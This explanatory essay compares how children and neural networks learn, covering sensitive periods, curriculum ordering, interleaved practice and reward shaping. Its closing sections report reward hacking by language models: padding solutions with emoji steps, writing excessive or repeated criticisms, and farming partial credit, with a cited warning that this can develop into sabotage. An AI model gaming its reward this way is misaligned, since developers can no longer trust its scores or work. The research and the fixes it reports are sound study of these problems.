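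This reply works for some skills but is much less convincing for mathematics, where models can solve problems that are new to them. At least some advanced reasoning therefore seems possible without an infant's grasp of objects and space. Piaget's claim may still be true of children, who have to start by handling things because they cannot read, but a model trained on the writing of adults can take a different route. The dependence that Liu and colleagues found is of a different kind, because capitalising a word is already part of turning "run" into "RUNNING".

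Models released after those in the table had similar weaknesses. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults got 94.1 per cent right, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7 per cent and GPT-5.2 got 34.4. The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. The children all came from one school, with 20 in each age group, so the exact gaps are uncertain. *KidVis* (2026) also found a substantial gap between 20 models and children aged six to seven.

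Both papers date from January 2026, and later models may do better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and lose the exact course of a line in the process. If so, much of the trouble comes from how the models process images, and better vision might fix it without the models having to go through anything like a missed developmental stage. Tan and colleagues point out that specialised vision networks can already do mental rotation.

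Poor vision is probably not the whole explanation, though. *CogToM* (2026), which tests how language models reason about other minds, reports scores mostly between 80 and 95 per cent on questions about emotions and desires, but a median of only about 20 per cent on questions about what somebody else can perceive. Three-year-olds usually know that a person on the other side of a card sees a different picture from the one they see.

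### Sensitive periods

A child who reaches one of Piaget's stages late can still catch up. Catching up is harder after a sensitive period, a span of development in which some experience has effects that later experience cannot fully replace. If surgeons remove a baby's cataracts too late, for example, her sight may never become normal.

*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) distinguishes three critical period effects in human language learning. People who start learning their first language late, as some deaf people do with sign language, never become fully fluent in it. A second language is harder to learn the later one starts. People seldom lose their first language completely unless they stop hearing it in childhood. Some Koreans adopted by French families as children could no longer recognise Korean as adults, even though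 they had lived in Korea for up to eight years before they were adopted.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. The brain may become less changeable as it matures, whatever the child experiences, or learning itself may fix the connections in place. Artificial networks can help tell the two explanations apart because they learn without maturing.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs that were blurred at first, much as a cataract blurs vision. The network recovered if they removed the blur early enough, but if they waited too long, it remained less accurate even after extensive training on sharp photographs. Turning the photographs upside down for a while did no lasting harm. The network had no built-in schedule of maturation, so a sensitive period can result from learning alone.

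In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues trained small language models on two languages, usually English with either German or Finnish, using 600 million tokens of each. Some models trained on both languages from the start, while others finished training on the first before starting the second. The models that started the second language late were as good at it as those that started early, or slightly better, but they forgot nearly all of the first. Training eight times longer on the first language did not prevent this. If models had a sensitive period like ours, the late starters should have been worse at the second language and kept the first.

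The researchers then imposed a sensitive period. After a model had learned its first language, they added a penalty for changing the weights that this language relied on most. During training on the second language, the model had to minimise

error on second language + λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the first language, wᵢ its current value, and Fᵢ an estimate of how much it matters to the first language. The number λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. When λ is zero, the model learns as before. With a large λ it keeps its first language and hardly learns the second. In between, both human effects appear together, with a partly preserved first language and a poorer second one.

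Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that a sensitive period for language is not an inevitable result of learning well. They add that this is only weak evidence that people have an inborn one. Their models might also have become harder to change under a different training procedure. Developers usually make smaller changes to the weights as training goes on, but the researchers restarted this process for the second language, which may have made the models easier to change again.

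The blurred photographs suggest another reason for the difference. Blur removes the fine edges that an image network uses to build everything else, while an upside-down photograph still has them. Learning a second language may be more like learning from upside-down photographs, since much of what a model learns from German text also helps with English. The researchers also tried the programming language Java as a first language, and it helped with English grammar more than most human languages did.

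### From matching curves to causes

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that similar learning curves in children and models are only a correlation and do not establish a shared mechanism. Warstadt and Frank, who both co-wrote the paper, had worked on some of these comparisons themselves.

Shah and colleagues recommend changing the training data, their order or the design of the network, and checking whether development changes as the theory predicts. Penalizing changes to the weights is one such intervention. It produced both effects in a model, so a loss of flexibility is enough to cause them there, but this doesn't establish that the human brain loses flexibility in the same way.

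One could test dependence by removing almost all capitalised words from a model's training text. If "RUNNING" depends on learning to capitalise, it should appear late, while "running" should appear on time. To test Piaget's infant abilities, a developer could train two otherwise identical models and give only one of them many videos of objects passing behind other objects. If that model also became better than the other at predicting what a set of gears will do, the early ability would have contributed to the later one. Outside researchers would need the versions saved during training to follow how this happened, and Tan and colleagues knew of no prominent family of vision-language models whose developers had released them.

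## Whether the order of lessons matters

The models that Liu and colleagues tested learned to copy strings before they learned to translate, although nobody had arranged their training text from easy to hard. Schools teach addition before algebra, and the reverse order would confuse students. AI researchers call a deliberate order of training material, usually from easy to hard, a curriculum, and they have been trying for more than thirty years to find out whether networks benefit from one.

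The weakest form of the claim that order matters is that a network turns out differently if it gets the same material in a different order. A stronger form is that easy-to-hard is the best order. Teachers usually favor this order because they think a pupil who hasn't grasped the easy lesson cannot understand the hard one. A curriculum might help a network for some other reason, such as making its weight changes less erratic, in which case the human theory would not explain why the method taken from it works.

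### Starting small

In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from a simplified English. Some sentences were simple, such as "boys chase dogs". Others had a clause inside them, such as "the boy who chases dogs sees girls", where "sees" has to agree with "boy", not the nearer "dogs". The network failed when Elman gave it the whole mixture from the start, but succeeded when he started with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the whole mixture when he limited its memory to a few words at first and then increased it. Elman called this the importance of starting small, and suggested that children's limited memory may help them learn language.

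Six years later, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar experiments and got the opposite result. Their networks could learn the complex language when trained on it from the start, and beginning with simple sentences tended to make them worse. They suspected that Elman's networks had failed because their initial weights were too close to zero. They also argued that a network starts small on its own, because it learns the links between neighbouring words before the links between distant ones. Liu and colleagues later found something similar in much larger models.

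Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made "curriculum learning" a standard term in 2009. One of their networks learned to recognise regular shapes, such as squares and circles, before rectangles and ellipses. Another learned to predict text using only the 5,000 most common words, then a growing vocabulary. Both did better than networks trained without a curriculum. Bengio and colleagues suggested a mathematical explanation that doesn't require the network to understand the easy examples. Those examples may pose a smoother version of the full problem, and the solution to that version is a good place to start searching for a solution to the full one.

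Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM competition have trained language models on child-sized corpora of 10 million or 100 million words. Entrants have sorted the text by sentence length, by variety of vocabulary or by source, with speech to children before encyclopaedia articles. Curricula were popular in the first round but mostly didn't help. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, note that they again showed no consistent benefit in the 2024 round. This is discouraging for the human theory, because a small corpus is where one would most expect careful teaching to help.

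### Separating order from selection

A curriculum often changes what a learner studies as well as when. A pupil who spends most of the year on easy books will read fewer hard ones, so if she does well, the reason may be the choice of books rather than their order. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models, and one of their experiments avoids this problem. They trained seven models, each with half a billion weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One model received the text in random order. The other six received it from easy to hard, each by a different measure of difficulty, such as the length of a text or the variety of its vocabulary.

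Five of the six models trained on ordered text were ahead of the random-order model for roughly the first 4 billion tokens. Their lead then shrank, and by the end most were level with the random-order model or slightly better. The most successful model, whose text was ordered by variety of vocabulary, had a best score 1.8 per cent higher than the random-order model's and needed 17.9 per cent fewer steps. The effect of order on how fast a model learns is therefore clearer than its effect on how much the model ends up knowing. Zhang and colleagues trained only one model for each order, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

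They report that curricula let models reach the level of random training 18 to 45 per cent sooner. The larger savings come from experiments in which they sampled from a bigger pool of text, and there order and selection are harder to separate. They divided the pool into N groups, from the easiest (i = 0) to the hardest (i = N − 1), and in one schedule they drew from group i

tᵢ = T × (N − i)² / (N² + (N − 1)² + … + 1²)

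tokens, where T is the total. With ten groups, the easiest supplies 100/385 of the text, or 26 per cent, and the hardest only 1/385, or about 0.3 per cent. A model on this schedule reads easy text first but also reads hardly any hard text. When "hard" meant text that an existing language model predicted badly, this schedule did better than two others that included more of the hard text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such text contains a lot of noise, so the schedule may have helped mainly by leaving out rubbish.

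Another schedule, which took equal amounts from every group, let a model reach the random-order model's best score in up to 39.5 per cent fewer steps. (The 45 per cent figure is for reaching 99.5 per cent of that score.) But a single progression from easy to hard was not always necessary. With one measure of difficulty, dividing training into ten rounds, each running from easy to hard, still saved 41.7 per cent of the steps. The researchers also got lasting gains of up to 3.5 per cent by using a curriculum only as a warm-up before random training.

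### What is easy for a network

Most curricula for language models use human ideas of difficulty. Schoenegger and colleagues suspected that this was why they had failed, and replaced those ideas with a measure taken from training itself. Every passage calls for a particular set of changes to the weights. A passage's influence is the average similarity between the changes it calls for and those that other passages call for:

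influence(z) = average over z′ of cos(g(z), g(z′))

where g(z) is the direction of the changes for passage z. The cosine is 1 if two passages push the weights in the same direction, 0 if their changes are unrelated, and −1 if they pull in opposite directions. A typical passage therefore has high influence and an odd one has low influence.

To get these scores, the researchers trained a model on text in random order and saved it after each of ten passes through the text. They then used the scores to order the training text for new models. They trained 84 models, one for each combination of two kinds of network, three small corpora and 14 orders. Their best model scored 59.2 per cent on a set of language tests, against 51.2 per cent for the same network trained in random order. On the standard BabyLM corpus, some gains exceeded ten percentage points.

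Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that curricula work if difficulty means difficulty for the model, but their results do not clearly favour any direction. Going from low to high influence was sometimes better than the reverse and sometimes worse. Alternating between blocks of low and high influence raised one network's score by 10.19 points. Training that network first on speech addressed to children, then on dialogue, simple encyclopaedia articles and books, raised its score by 11.77 points, though orders of this kind did poorly overall. The network's score in random order was unusually low, and almost every other order improved on it. Perhaps it benefited from some regularity in the order, or had a lot of room to improve.

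The method also requires developers to train one model in full before they can plan the next model's lessons. Some developers instead choose tasks during training, based on how often the model currently succeeds at them.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, show that text that is easy for a model can be very different from text that is easy for a child. They sorted a large mixed corpus in three ways: by the average age at which people learn its words, by how common the words are, and by the variety of its verbs. Trained models tended to predict texts with low scores on each measure more easily, so those texts came first. For word frequency, this meant starting with rare words. The early texts included a lot of computer code, which is fairly predictable because it is repetitive. The software also gave words missing from its dictionaries a score of zero, so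 the age measure could rate code as easier than verse written for young children.

Ordering the training text by the age at which children learn its words comes closest to a child's experience, but it gave no consistent advantage on grammar tests. Ordering it by verb variety raised scores on one type of question by about nine points on average, though not in the model with 410 million weights. Starting with rare words lowered scores on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

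### The same phases in a different order

Elgaar and Amiri trained models with between 14 million and 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. Models of the same size were trained on the same samples, and only the order differed. To see whether a curriculum changes how models develop, they calculated 14 statistics from the smallest models' weights at intervals during training, then used a statistical method to divide training into phases in which those statistics behaved similarly. The models went through the same five phases under every order, but spent different amounts of time in each.

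This finding counts against the idea that a better lesson order sends a model down an entirely new path. It doesn't establish Piaget's view that teaching can at most speed up a fixed sequence, because the phases are patterns in the weights and nothing shows that each one depends on the one before. A division into only five phases could also miss smaller changes.

The orders did affect how steadily the smaller models learned. Different passages call for different weight changes, and the gradient noise scale compares this disagreement with the average change:

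noise scale = variance of the changes / (average change)²

If a model had a single weight and its training passages would change that weight by 1, 3, 1 and 3, the average change would be 2 and the variance 1, giving a noise scale of 0.25. If the changes were −3, 7, −3 and 7, the average would still be 2, but the variance would be 25 and the noise scale 6.25. In models with up to 70 million weights, random order generally produced more noise than the curricula did. Late in training, random-order models with up to 160 million weights also got worse at predicting text, and their final layers showed signs of running out of capacity. The differences were much smaller at 410 million weights and above.

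The researchers also trained a model with 31 million weights on the verb-variety order in reverse. This model didn't get the advantage that the original order had given late in training, so the direction mattered, at least for this small model. But sorting the corpus also changed when code, scientific abstracts and ordinary web pages appeared, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped. Reducing noise is also not the same as giving a pupil the knowledge she needs for the next lesson. The results give little reason to sort a corpus this way for much larger models.

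Developers of large models do order training data on a coarser scale. Elgaar and Amiri mention OLMo 2, which had a long phase of general pre-training followed by a shorter one with a larger share of high-quality sources. This changes the selection of data as well as its order, so good results would not show that the order alone was responsible.

### Learning an infant's concepts first

The strongest evidence for a human-like order comes from tasks where an early concept is plainly useful later. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) bases its experiments on a study of babies by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. A girl moves towards a cake rather than a bag, and then the two objects swap places. She should follow the cake, but a suitcase that moved the same way should repeat its earlier path, because it has no goal.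 To predict what comes next, a learner needs to know whether the thing that moved is animate.

In the first experiment, one network received the label "animate" or "non-animate" with each picture, while the other had to work out the difference. The network with labels reached 100 per cent accuracy. The other reached about 80 per cent, and only 87 per cent with four times as many examples. This shows that the concept is useful, but the first network had extra information, so the experiment doesn't test order.

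A later experiment comes closer. The researchers added two pictures at the start of each sequence, showing whether the thing could move by itself. One network first learned to tell animate from inanimate things using these pictures, then used the result to make its predictions, which were almost perfect. The other network received all the pictures together and had to learn the whole task at once. It scored about 60 per cent with the smallest set of examples and 85 per cent with the largest.

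Here the early lesson seems to help for the reason a teacher would give. But somebody had to know that animacy was the right concept and train the first network on it, which gave that network practice with correct answers that the second never had. Treger and Ullman compared two lessons with one, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. A test of order could give both networks both lessons, teaching animacy first to one and last to the other.

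A model can acquire the concept without following an infant's order of lessons. The researchers also gave 200 adults and eight commercial models similar problems as short videos. Adults made the right prediction for 75 per cent of the animate things and 81 per cent of the inanimate ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 85 and 88 per cent, although its training included no deliberate infant stage. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37 and 94 per cent, so it usually predicted that a girl would repeat her path, as a ball would.

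Infants also arrange some of their own lessons. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) used video recorded from an infant's viewpoint during play, in which the child looks at one toy for a long time before turning to another. It reports that a simple learner improved faster on pictures in this sort of order than in random order. A result from a few toys is rather weak evidence about large networks, which often have trouble when they train on one subject for a long time.

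### Blocked and interleaved practice

A tennis coach can spend an hour on serves and the next on volleys, or mix the two for both hours. Psychologists call these blocked and interleaved practice. Neither is an easy-to-hard order, since serves may be no easier than volleys. In an experiment by Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork (2008), students learned to recognise painters' styles better when different artists' paintings were mixed, although most thought grouping them by artist had helped more. One explanation is that mixing lets people see how similar painters differ.

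Mixing lessons helps a network for another reason. Learning something new changes weights that also store older lessons, and the network can lose those lessons almost entirely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a program should score a genuine invoice 1 and a fake one 0. The two invoices have ten features each and share nine of them. An invoice's score is the sum of its features' weights. All the weights start at zero, and a correction changes all ten of an invoice's weights by the same amount.

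If the program trains on the genuine invoice until it scores it correctly, all ten of that invoice's weights become 0.1. The fake now scores 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. If the program then trains only on the fake, it has to lower the fake's ten weights by 0.09 each to bring the score to 0. The nine shared weights are now 0.01, so the genuine invoice scores 9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.19, and the program has forgotten most of its first lesson. If it keeps alternating between the two, the remaining error shrinks by 19 per cent each round and is below 0.02 after twenty rounds. Some weights get both invoices right, but the program doesn't reach them by finishing one lesson before starting the other.

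When Constantinescu and colleagues trained language models on one language and then another, the models lost nearly all of the first. A developer who teaches a model good values first therefore can't assume that the model will keep them through later training.

Timo Flesch and colleagues (2018) had people and networks learn which trees would grow well in each of two gardens. Leafiness mattered in one garden and the number of branches in the other. People who practised with one garden at a time did better on a final mixed test than people who had kept switching, but networks that practised with one garden at a time forgot the first garden while learning the second.

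### When the lesson is in the prompt

The networks described so far learned by changing their weights. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compares this with in-context learning, in which the weights stay the same. (This Frank is a neuroscientist at Brown University, not the Frank who studied children's vocabulary.) The comparison uses a puzzle with 25 animals, one for each combination of five colours and five kinds. Each animal has a place on a five-by-five grid, where its colour determines its column and its kind determines its row. Learners see where nine of the animals go and have to work out where the other 16 go.

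In an earlier study with people, the nine examples were one kind of animal in all five colours and one colour in all five kinds, with one animal in both groups. When the examples came in these groups, 47 of 58 people worked out the remaining places, compared with 36 of 60 when the same sort of examples came in mixed order.

Russin and colleagues first trained new networks on the puzzle by changing their weights. With grouped examples, the networks forgot the first group while learning the second. With mixed examples, they learned the nine places but did badly on the other 16. The researchers then trained networks on many such puzzles, until they could solve a new one from examples in their input without any change to their weights. These networks generalised almost perfectly from grouped examples and less well from mixed ones, as people do.

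But the practice puzzles had also been grouped, and the researchers confirmed that this was why the networks preferred grouped examples. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had no special practice, yet both solved the puzzle better when the examples in the prompt were grouped. An earlier version of the paper, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), suggests that the models learn this preference from human writing, which tends to put related things together. People may write that way partly because of how their memory works. If so, the models have acquired a human preference without the memory mechanism that helped produce it.

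People learn some categories better from grouped examples and others from mixed ones. In another experiment, people sorted lines into two categories. Grouping helped by 0.47 standard deviations when a simple rule separated the categories, such as one based on length alone. Mixing helped by 0.33 standard deviations when the categories depended on length and angle together. The table compares this pattern with the networks' results.

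| Learner | With a simple rule | Without a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | Grouped practice is better | Mixed practice is better |
| Network learning by weight changes | Mixed practice is better | Mixed practice is better |
| Network learning in context | Grouped practice is better | Does badly |

A network that could learn both ways reproduced the human pattern. When it found the rule in context, it made few errors, so its weights hardly changed. Without a simple rule, it made many errors, which changed its weights and made mixed practice the better choice. When the researchers made it harder for the network to use the examples in its input, it learned more slowly but retained more after they removed the examples. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in people, whose errors prompt the brain to update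 long-term memory.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave people and very small transformers a task that they could solve either by memorising the answer for each picture or by discovering a rule that also worked for new pictures. Varied examples led both people and networks to the rule, while constant repetition led both to memorise. But when varied and repeated examples were mixed throughout training, 62 per cent of the networks learned to do both, compared with 34 per cent of the people.

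The researchers then presented the varied and repeated examples separately. People who saw the varied ones first used the rule better than people who saw the repeated ones first, and remembered individual pictures just as well. People could build on what they had learned earlier, but these networks learned whichever strategy the first half of training encouraged and then lost it in the second half.

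### Two lesson plans for one model

Suppose a developer wants a language model to solve the animal puzzle. A user who needs help only once can put the nine examples in the prompt, with the elephants together:

- red elephant: 1 across, 4 up
- blue elephant: 3 across, 4 up
- green elephant: 5 across, 4 up

The colour changes while the height stays at 4, so it is easy to see that colour determines the position across. The remaining elephants come next, then the other red animals, including a red alligator at 1 across and 2 up. The model can now combine "blue" from one group with "alligator" from the other, and place a blue alligator at 3 across and 2 up. If the examples were mixed, colour and kind would often change together, and the model would have to find both patterns at once.

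If the developer wants the model to remember the puzzle without a prompt, the same order could do harm during fine-tuning. While training on elephants, the model can reduce its errors by making "4 up" more likely for every animal. While training on red animals, it can do the same with "1 across", and its answer for a blue elephant may then drift from 3 across to 1. Shuffling the examples makes these shortcuts less useful, because they are likely to be wrong for the next animal.

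Even the small networks that learned from shuffled examples, though, failed on the 16 places they had not seen. The developer could instead put the grouped examples in the model's prompt, check and shuffle the answers it gives, and fine-tune it on them, as with the town archive's calendar. It is still untested whether a large model would need the shuffling as much as the small networks did, because Russin and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

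## Reward and punishment

A learner that works for rewards has to find the right answers itself, without examples that supply them as in the animal puzzle. In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open with a simple action, such as pulling a loop of string. The cats clawed around until they happened on the right action, and they got out faster over repeated trials. Thorndike later gave the name "law of effect" to the principle that an action followed by satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation.

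Skinner, like Turing, defined reward only by its effect on behaviour, without reference to satisfaction, so behaviourism and machine learning start from much the same idea of reward. *Therapists’ Expressions of Agreement in Therapeutic Conversations With Chinese Children With ASD* uses the same kind of definition and counts a therapist's agreement as a reinforcer, along with stickers and snacks.

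### What behaviourism shares with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed Skinner's word "shaping" for extra rewards that guide a learner towards a goal. When Skinner taught a pigeon to turn in a full circle, he stopped feeding it for a slight turn once it could turn further. Designers of machine rewards, however, often keep the extra rewards throughout training.

Both fields also came to think that learning depends on surprise. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that, in its simplest form, is

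new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)

With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, an animal's expectation rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, so it learns less from each reward than from the one before. The rule has the same form as the one that adjusted the letter classifier's weights. In the 1990s, researchers found that dopamine cells in monkeys' brains responded strongly to unexpected juice but hardly at all to juice that the monkeys could predict from a signal.

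Language models can learn from a similar comparison. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times. They gave each attempt an "advantage"

A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is the attempt's reward, μ the average reward of the 16 attempts and σ their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73. If 12 are correct, the figure is only 0.58. A success therefore counts for more on a problem that the model usually fails, although the model itself need not expect anything, because the program calculates the average.

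This formula has two consequences that would have surprised Skinner. First, if all 16 attempts earn nothing, none is better than average, so the rewards don't change the model's behavior, whereas a rat eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. Second, the formula removes the difference between reward and punishment, since scores of 1 and 0 have the same effect as scores of 0 and −1. Children do respond differently to the two: a child who is smacked for every mistake learns quite different things from one who is given a sweet for every success, including fear of the teacher who does the smacking.

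Rewards can teach useless habits to both animals and language models. Skinner fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and several developed rituals, such as turning anticlockwise between meals. When a language model's solution succeeds, training usually reinforces every word of it, including any mistakes. Rahman and colleagues tried withholding reinforcement from the incorrect steps.

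### Whether a model wants its reward

A hungry rat eats the food it gets as a reward, whereas a model's reward goes to the program that adjusts its weights and doesn't normally appear in the text the model reads. When training ends, the rewards stop, but the model keeps behaving as it did before.

None of this rules out a model wanting reward, but frequent behaviour is poor evidence of wanting, even in rats. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer released pellets, they pressed it less, so they had been pressing at least partly to get pellets. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, apparently out of habit.

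A developer could try something similar by telling a trained model, in its prompt, that the answers it has learned to give will now score nothing. If the model still gave those answers, they would look like a habit. If it switched to answers that now scored well, it might be pursuing the score, or it might just be treating the prompt as an instruction. Neither result would show that the model enjoyed anything.

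### Praise as a message

Behaviourists assumed that people who reward a child are using reinforcement. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They imagine a two-year-old, Alex, whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, and so may want to go every five minutes. Or he might conclude from the candy that he did the right thing.

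In their first experiment, 39 people trained cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog was supposed to walk two tiles up and two tiles right to a house, keeping off the four garden tiles. People watched 24 dogs make one move each, and responded with anything from an electric shock to "a few delicious treats". They also judged which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. By those judgements, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that would make it worthwhile for a dog to walk in a loop. On average, a dog that walked through the garden and back to the start would have gained a net reward of 1.20, on a scale where the treats count as 1.

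People might give generous rewards at first and then cut back. In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog that was programmed to improve regardless of what they did, and then to walk perfectly for seven days. Their rewards shrank but stayed above zero, and by the end the dog earned roughly nothing for the loop through the garden. This is the paper's best evidence that people eventually adjust, though slowly.

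Three further studies, each with 180 people, used learners that actually responded to feedback. Some learners maximised reward, and others treated the feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to enter the house. The reward maximisers tended to walk up and down the path collecting praise. People watched this for up to ten game days and didn't cut the rewards any more than they did for the other learners. Results were similar when the learner was a cartoon boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

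Ho and colleagues argue that real children and dogs probably take such feedback as communication, since they learn from it. That is plausible, but a real dog gets tired and has its own reasons for going indoors, so it might never discover a loop. Nobody in these experiments taught a real dog or child. The messages aren't arbitrary signals, because nobody would use a shock to mean "correct". People seem to see punishment as communication too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that sends a message but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that leaves the offender worse off.

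### Three steps from the door

A small example shows how a loop arises. A learner stands three steps from a door. The teacher gives it 1 point for each step towards the door, nothing for a step back, and 5 points for reaching the door, which ends the lesson. Walking straight to the door earns 3 + 5 = 8 points. Stepping back and forth for 20 steps earns 10, because half the steps are towards the door. If the lesson can last only 20 steps, the learner does best by stepping back and forth for 16 steps and then walking to the door, which earns 8 + 3 + 5 = 16.

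What the learner does also depends on how much it values later rewards. Reinforcement learning multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay. Suppose the learner is one step from the door and the lesson has no time limit. Leaving earns 6. Repeatedly stepping back and returning earns γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which comes to 4.7 if γ is 0.9 and 9.7 if γ is 0.95. The learner therefore leaves if γ is 0.9 but stays for ever if it is 0.95. Ho and colleagues similarly found that the programs best at maximising reward tended to be the hardest for people to teach.

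A learner that treated the same feedback as a message about what the teacher wants would soon head for the door. Suppose it thinks the teacher is equally likely to want it to go to the door or stay away, and that the teacher praises 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. Praise for a step forward makes "go to the door" nine times as likely as "stay away". Silence after a step back multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1. The silence is as informative as the praise, although a reward maximiser would count it as zero. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built algorithms that interpret feedback, including a trainer's silence, in this way.

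Specialists have also created reward loops by accident. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. Klassen (2016) quotes their account as a warning in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

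A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without creating loops. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the door example, let Φ be minus the distance to the door and let γ be 1. A step from distance 3 to distance 2 still adds −2 − (−3) = 1, but a step back now subtracts 1. A loop ends at the same distance from the door as it started, so these additions and subtractions sum to zero.

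| What the learner does | Nothing for a step back | Minus 1 for a step back |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight out | 8 | 8 |
| Steps to and fro for 20 steps | 10 | 0 |
| Steps to and fro for 16 steps, then walks out | 16 | 8 |

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which behaviour is best. Without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best behaviour unchanged. When γ is 1, the potential must also be zero at the goal, as it is at this door. Slow and fast routes to the door now bring the same total reward, so a designer who wants the learner to get there quickly has to set γ below 1 or subtract some reward for each step.

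Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for many learners these extra rewards have the same effect as suitable starting estimates of how good each move is. The potential therefore works more like a hint than a reward. But someone has to know how far each situation is from the goal, which is easy when the task is to reach a door but hard when it is to prove a theorem. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot training has used simpler added rewards that lack the guarantee.

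### Language models that collect praise

Mathematics teachers give marks for students' working, and developers of language models do something similar with a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution. A favourable judgement means "this step is correct", but reinforcement learning treats it as a reward to maximise. This puts the developer in the same position as the people who praised the cartoon dogs.

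In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small model for the right answer and for each step in its reasoning. The model did worse than when they rewarded only right answers. When they asked it for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, its first few steps were sensible and scored above 0.9 each. It then kept adding steps that consisted of an emoji or a word such as "nothing". These scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but there were so many that the total reached 146.42.

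One repair, Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. It works much like the formula of Ng and colleagues, because the differences largely cancel and padding no longer earns extra reward. Another, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so steps can lose reward but never gain it. The sign of a reward does matter here, because the model decides how many steps to take. Both repairs made training more stable.

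More than a year later, developers were still running into the same problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to criticise other models' answers, with a reward for resembling human critics. The researchers first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made, and the model learned to write far too many criticisms. A model that makes 40 points, including all three of the human's, has a recall of 100 per cent. They switched to F1, which combines recall with the share of the model's points that match the human's. The same list has an F1 of only 0.14. Late in training, the model began repeating identical criticisms. Its reward for resembling human critics rose while its reward for the final outcome fell. The researchers then had the grader check for repetition first.

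*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) includes a deduction of 0.3 for repeating early steps, which models often do to "farm" partial credit. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports studies in which models learned to write many correct but unnecessary steps, or hardly any steps, without getting more answers right. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added reward gives models something else to exploit, and cites evidence that exploiting rewards can develop into sabotage.

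Judging each step can still help if the model isn't rewarded for each one separately. In the most successful version that Rahman and colleagues tested, the judge explained its view of every step but gave a single verdict on the whole solution. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 34.5 to 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for training on known right answers. Rahman and colleagues also describe a reward that gives 40 per cent of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60 per cent to the verdict. Under that formula, a failed solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30, and adding 16 trivial but correct steps raises the reward to 0.38.

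### Studying for the test

Pupils can also earn marks without learning the subject. One taking a history exam may memorise last year's model answers, or put every date he knows into his essay in case the examiner is looking for one of them. The model that wrote too many criticisms did much the same. The later remedy was to give no second mark for the same point, as examiners do.

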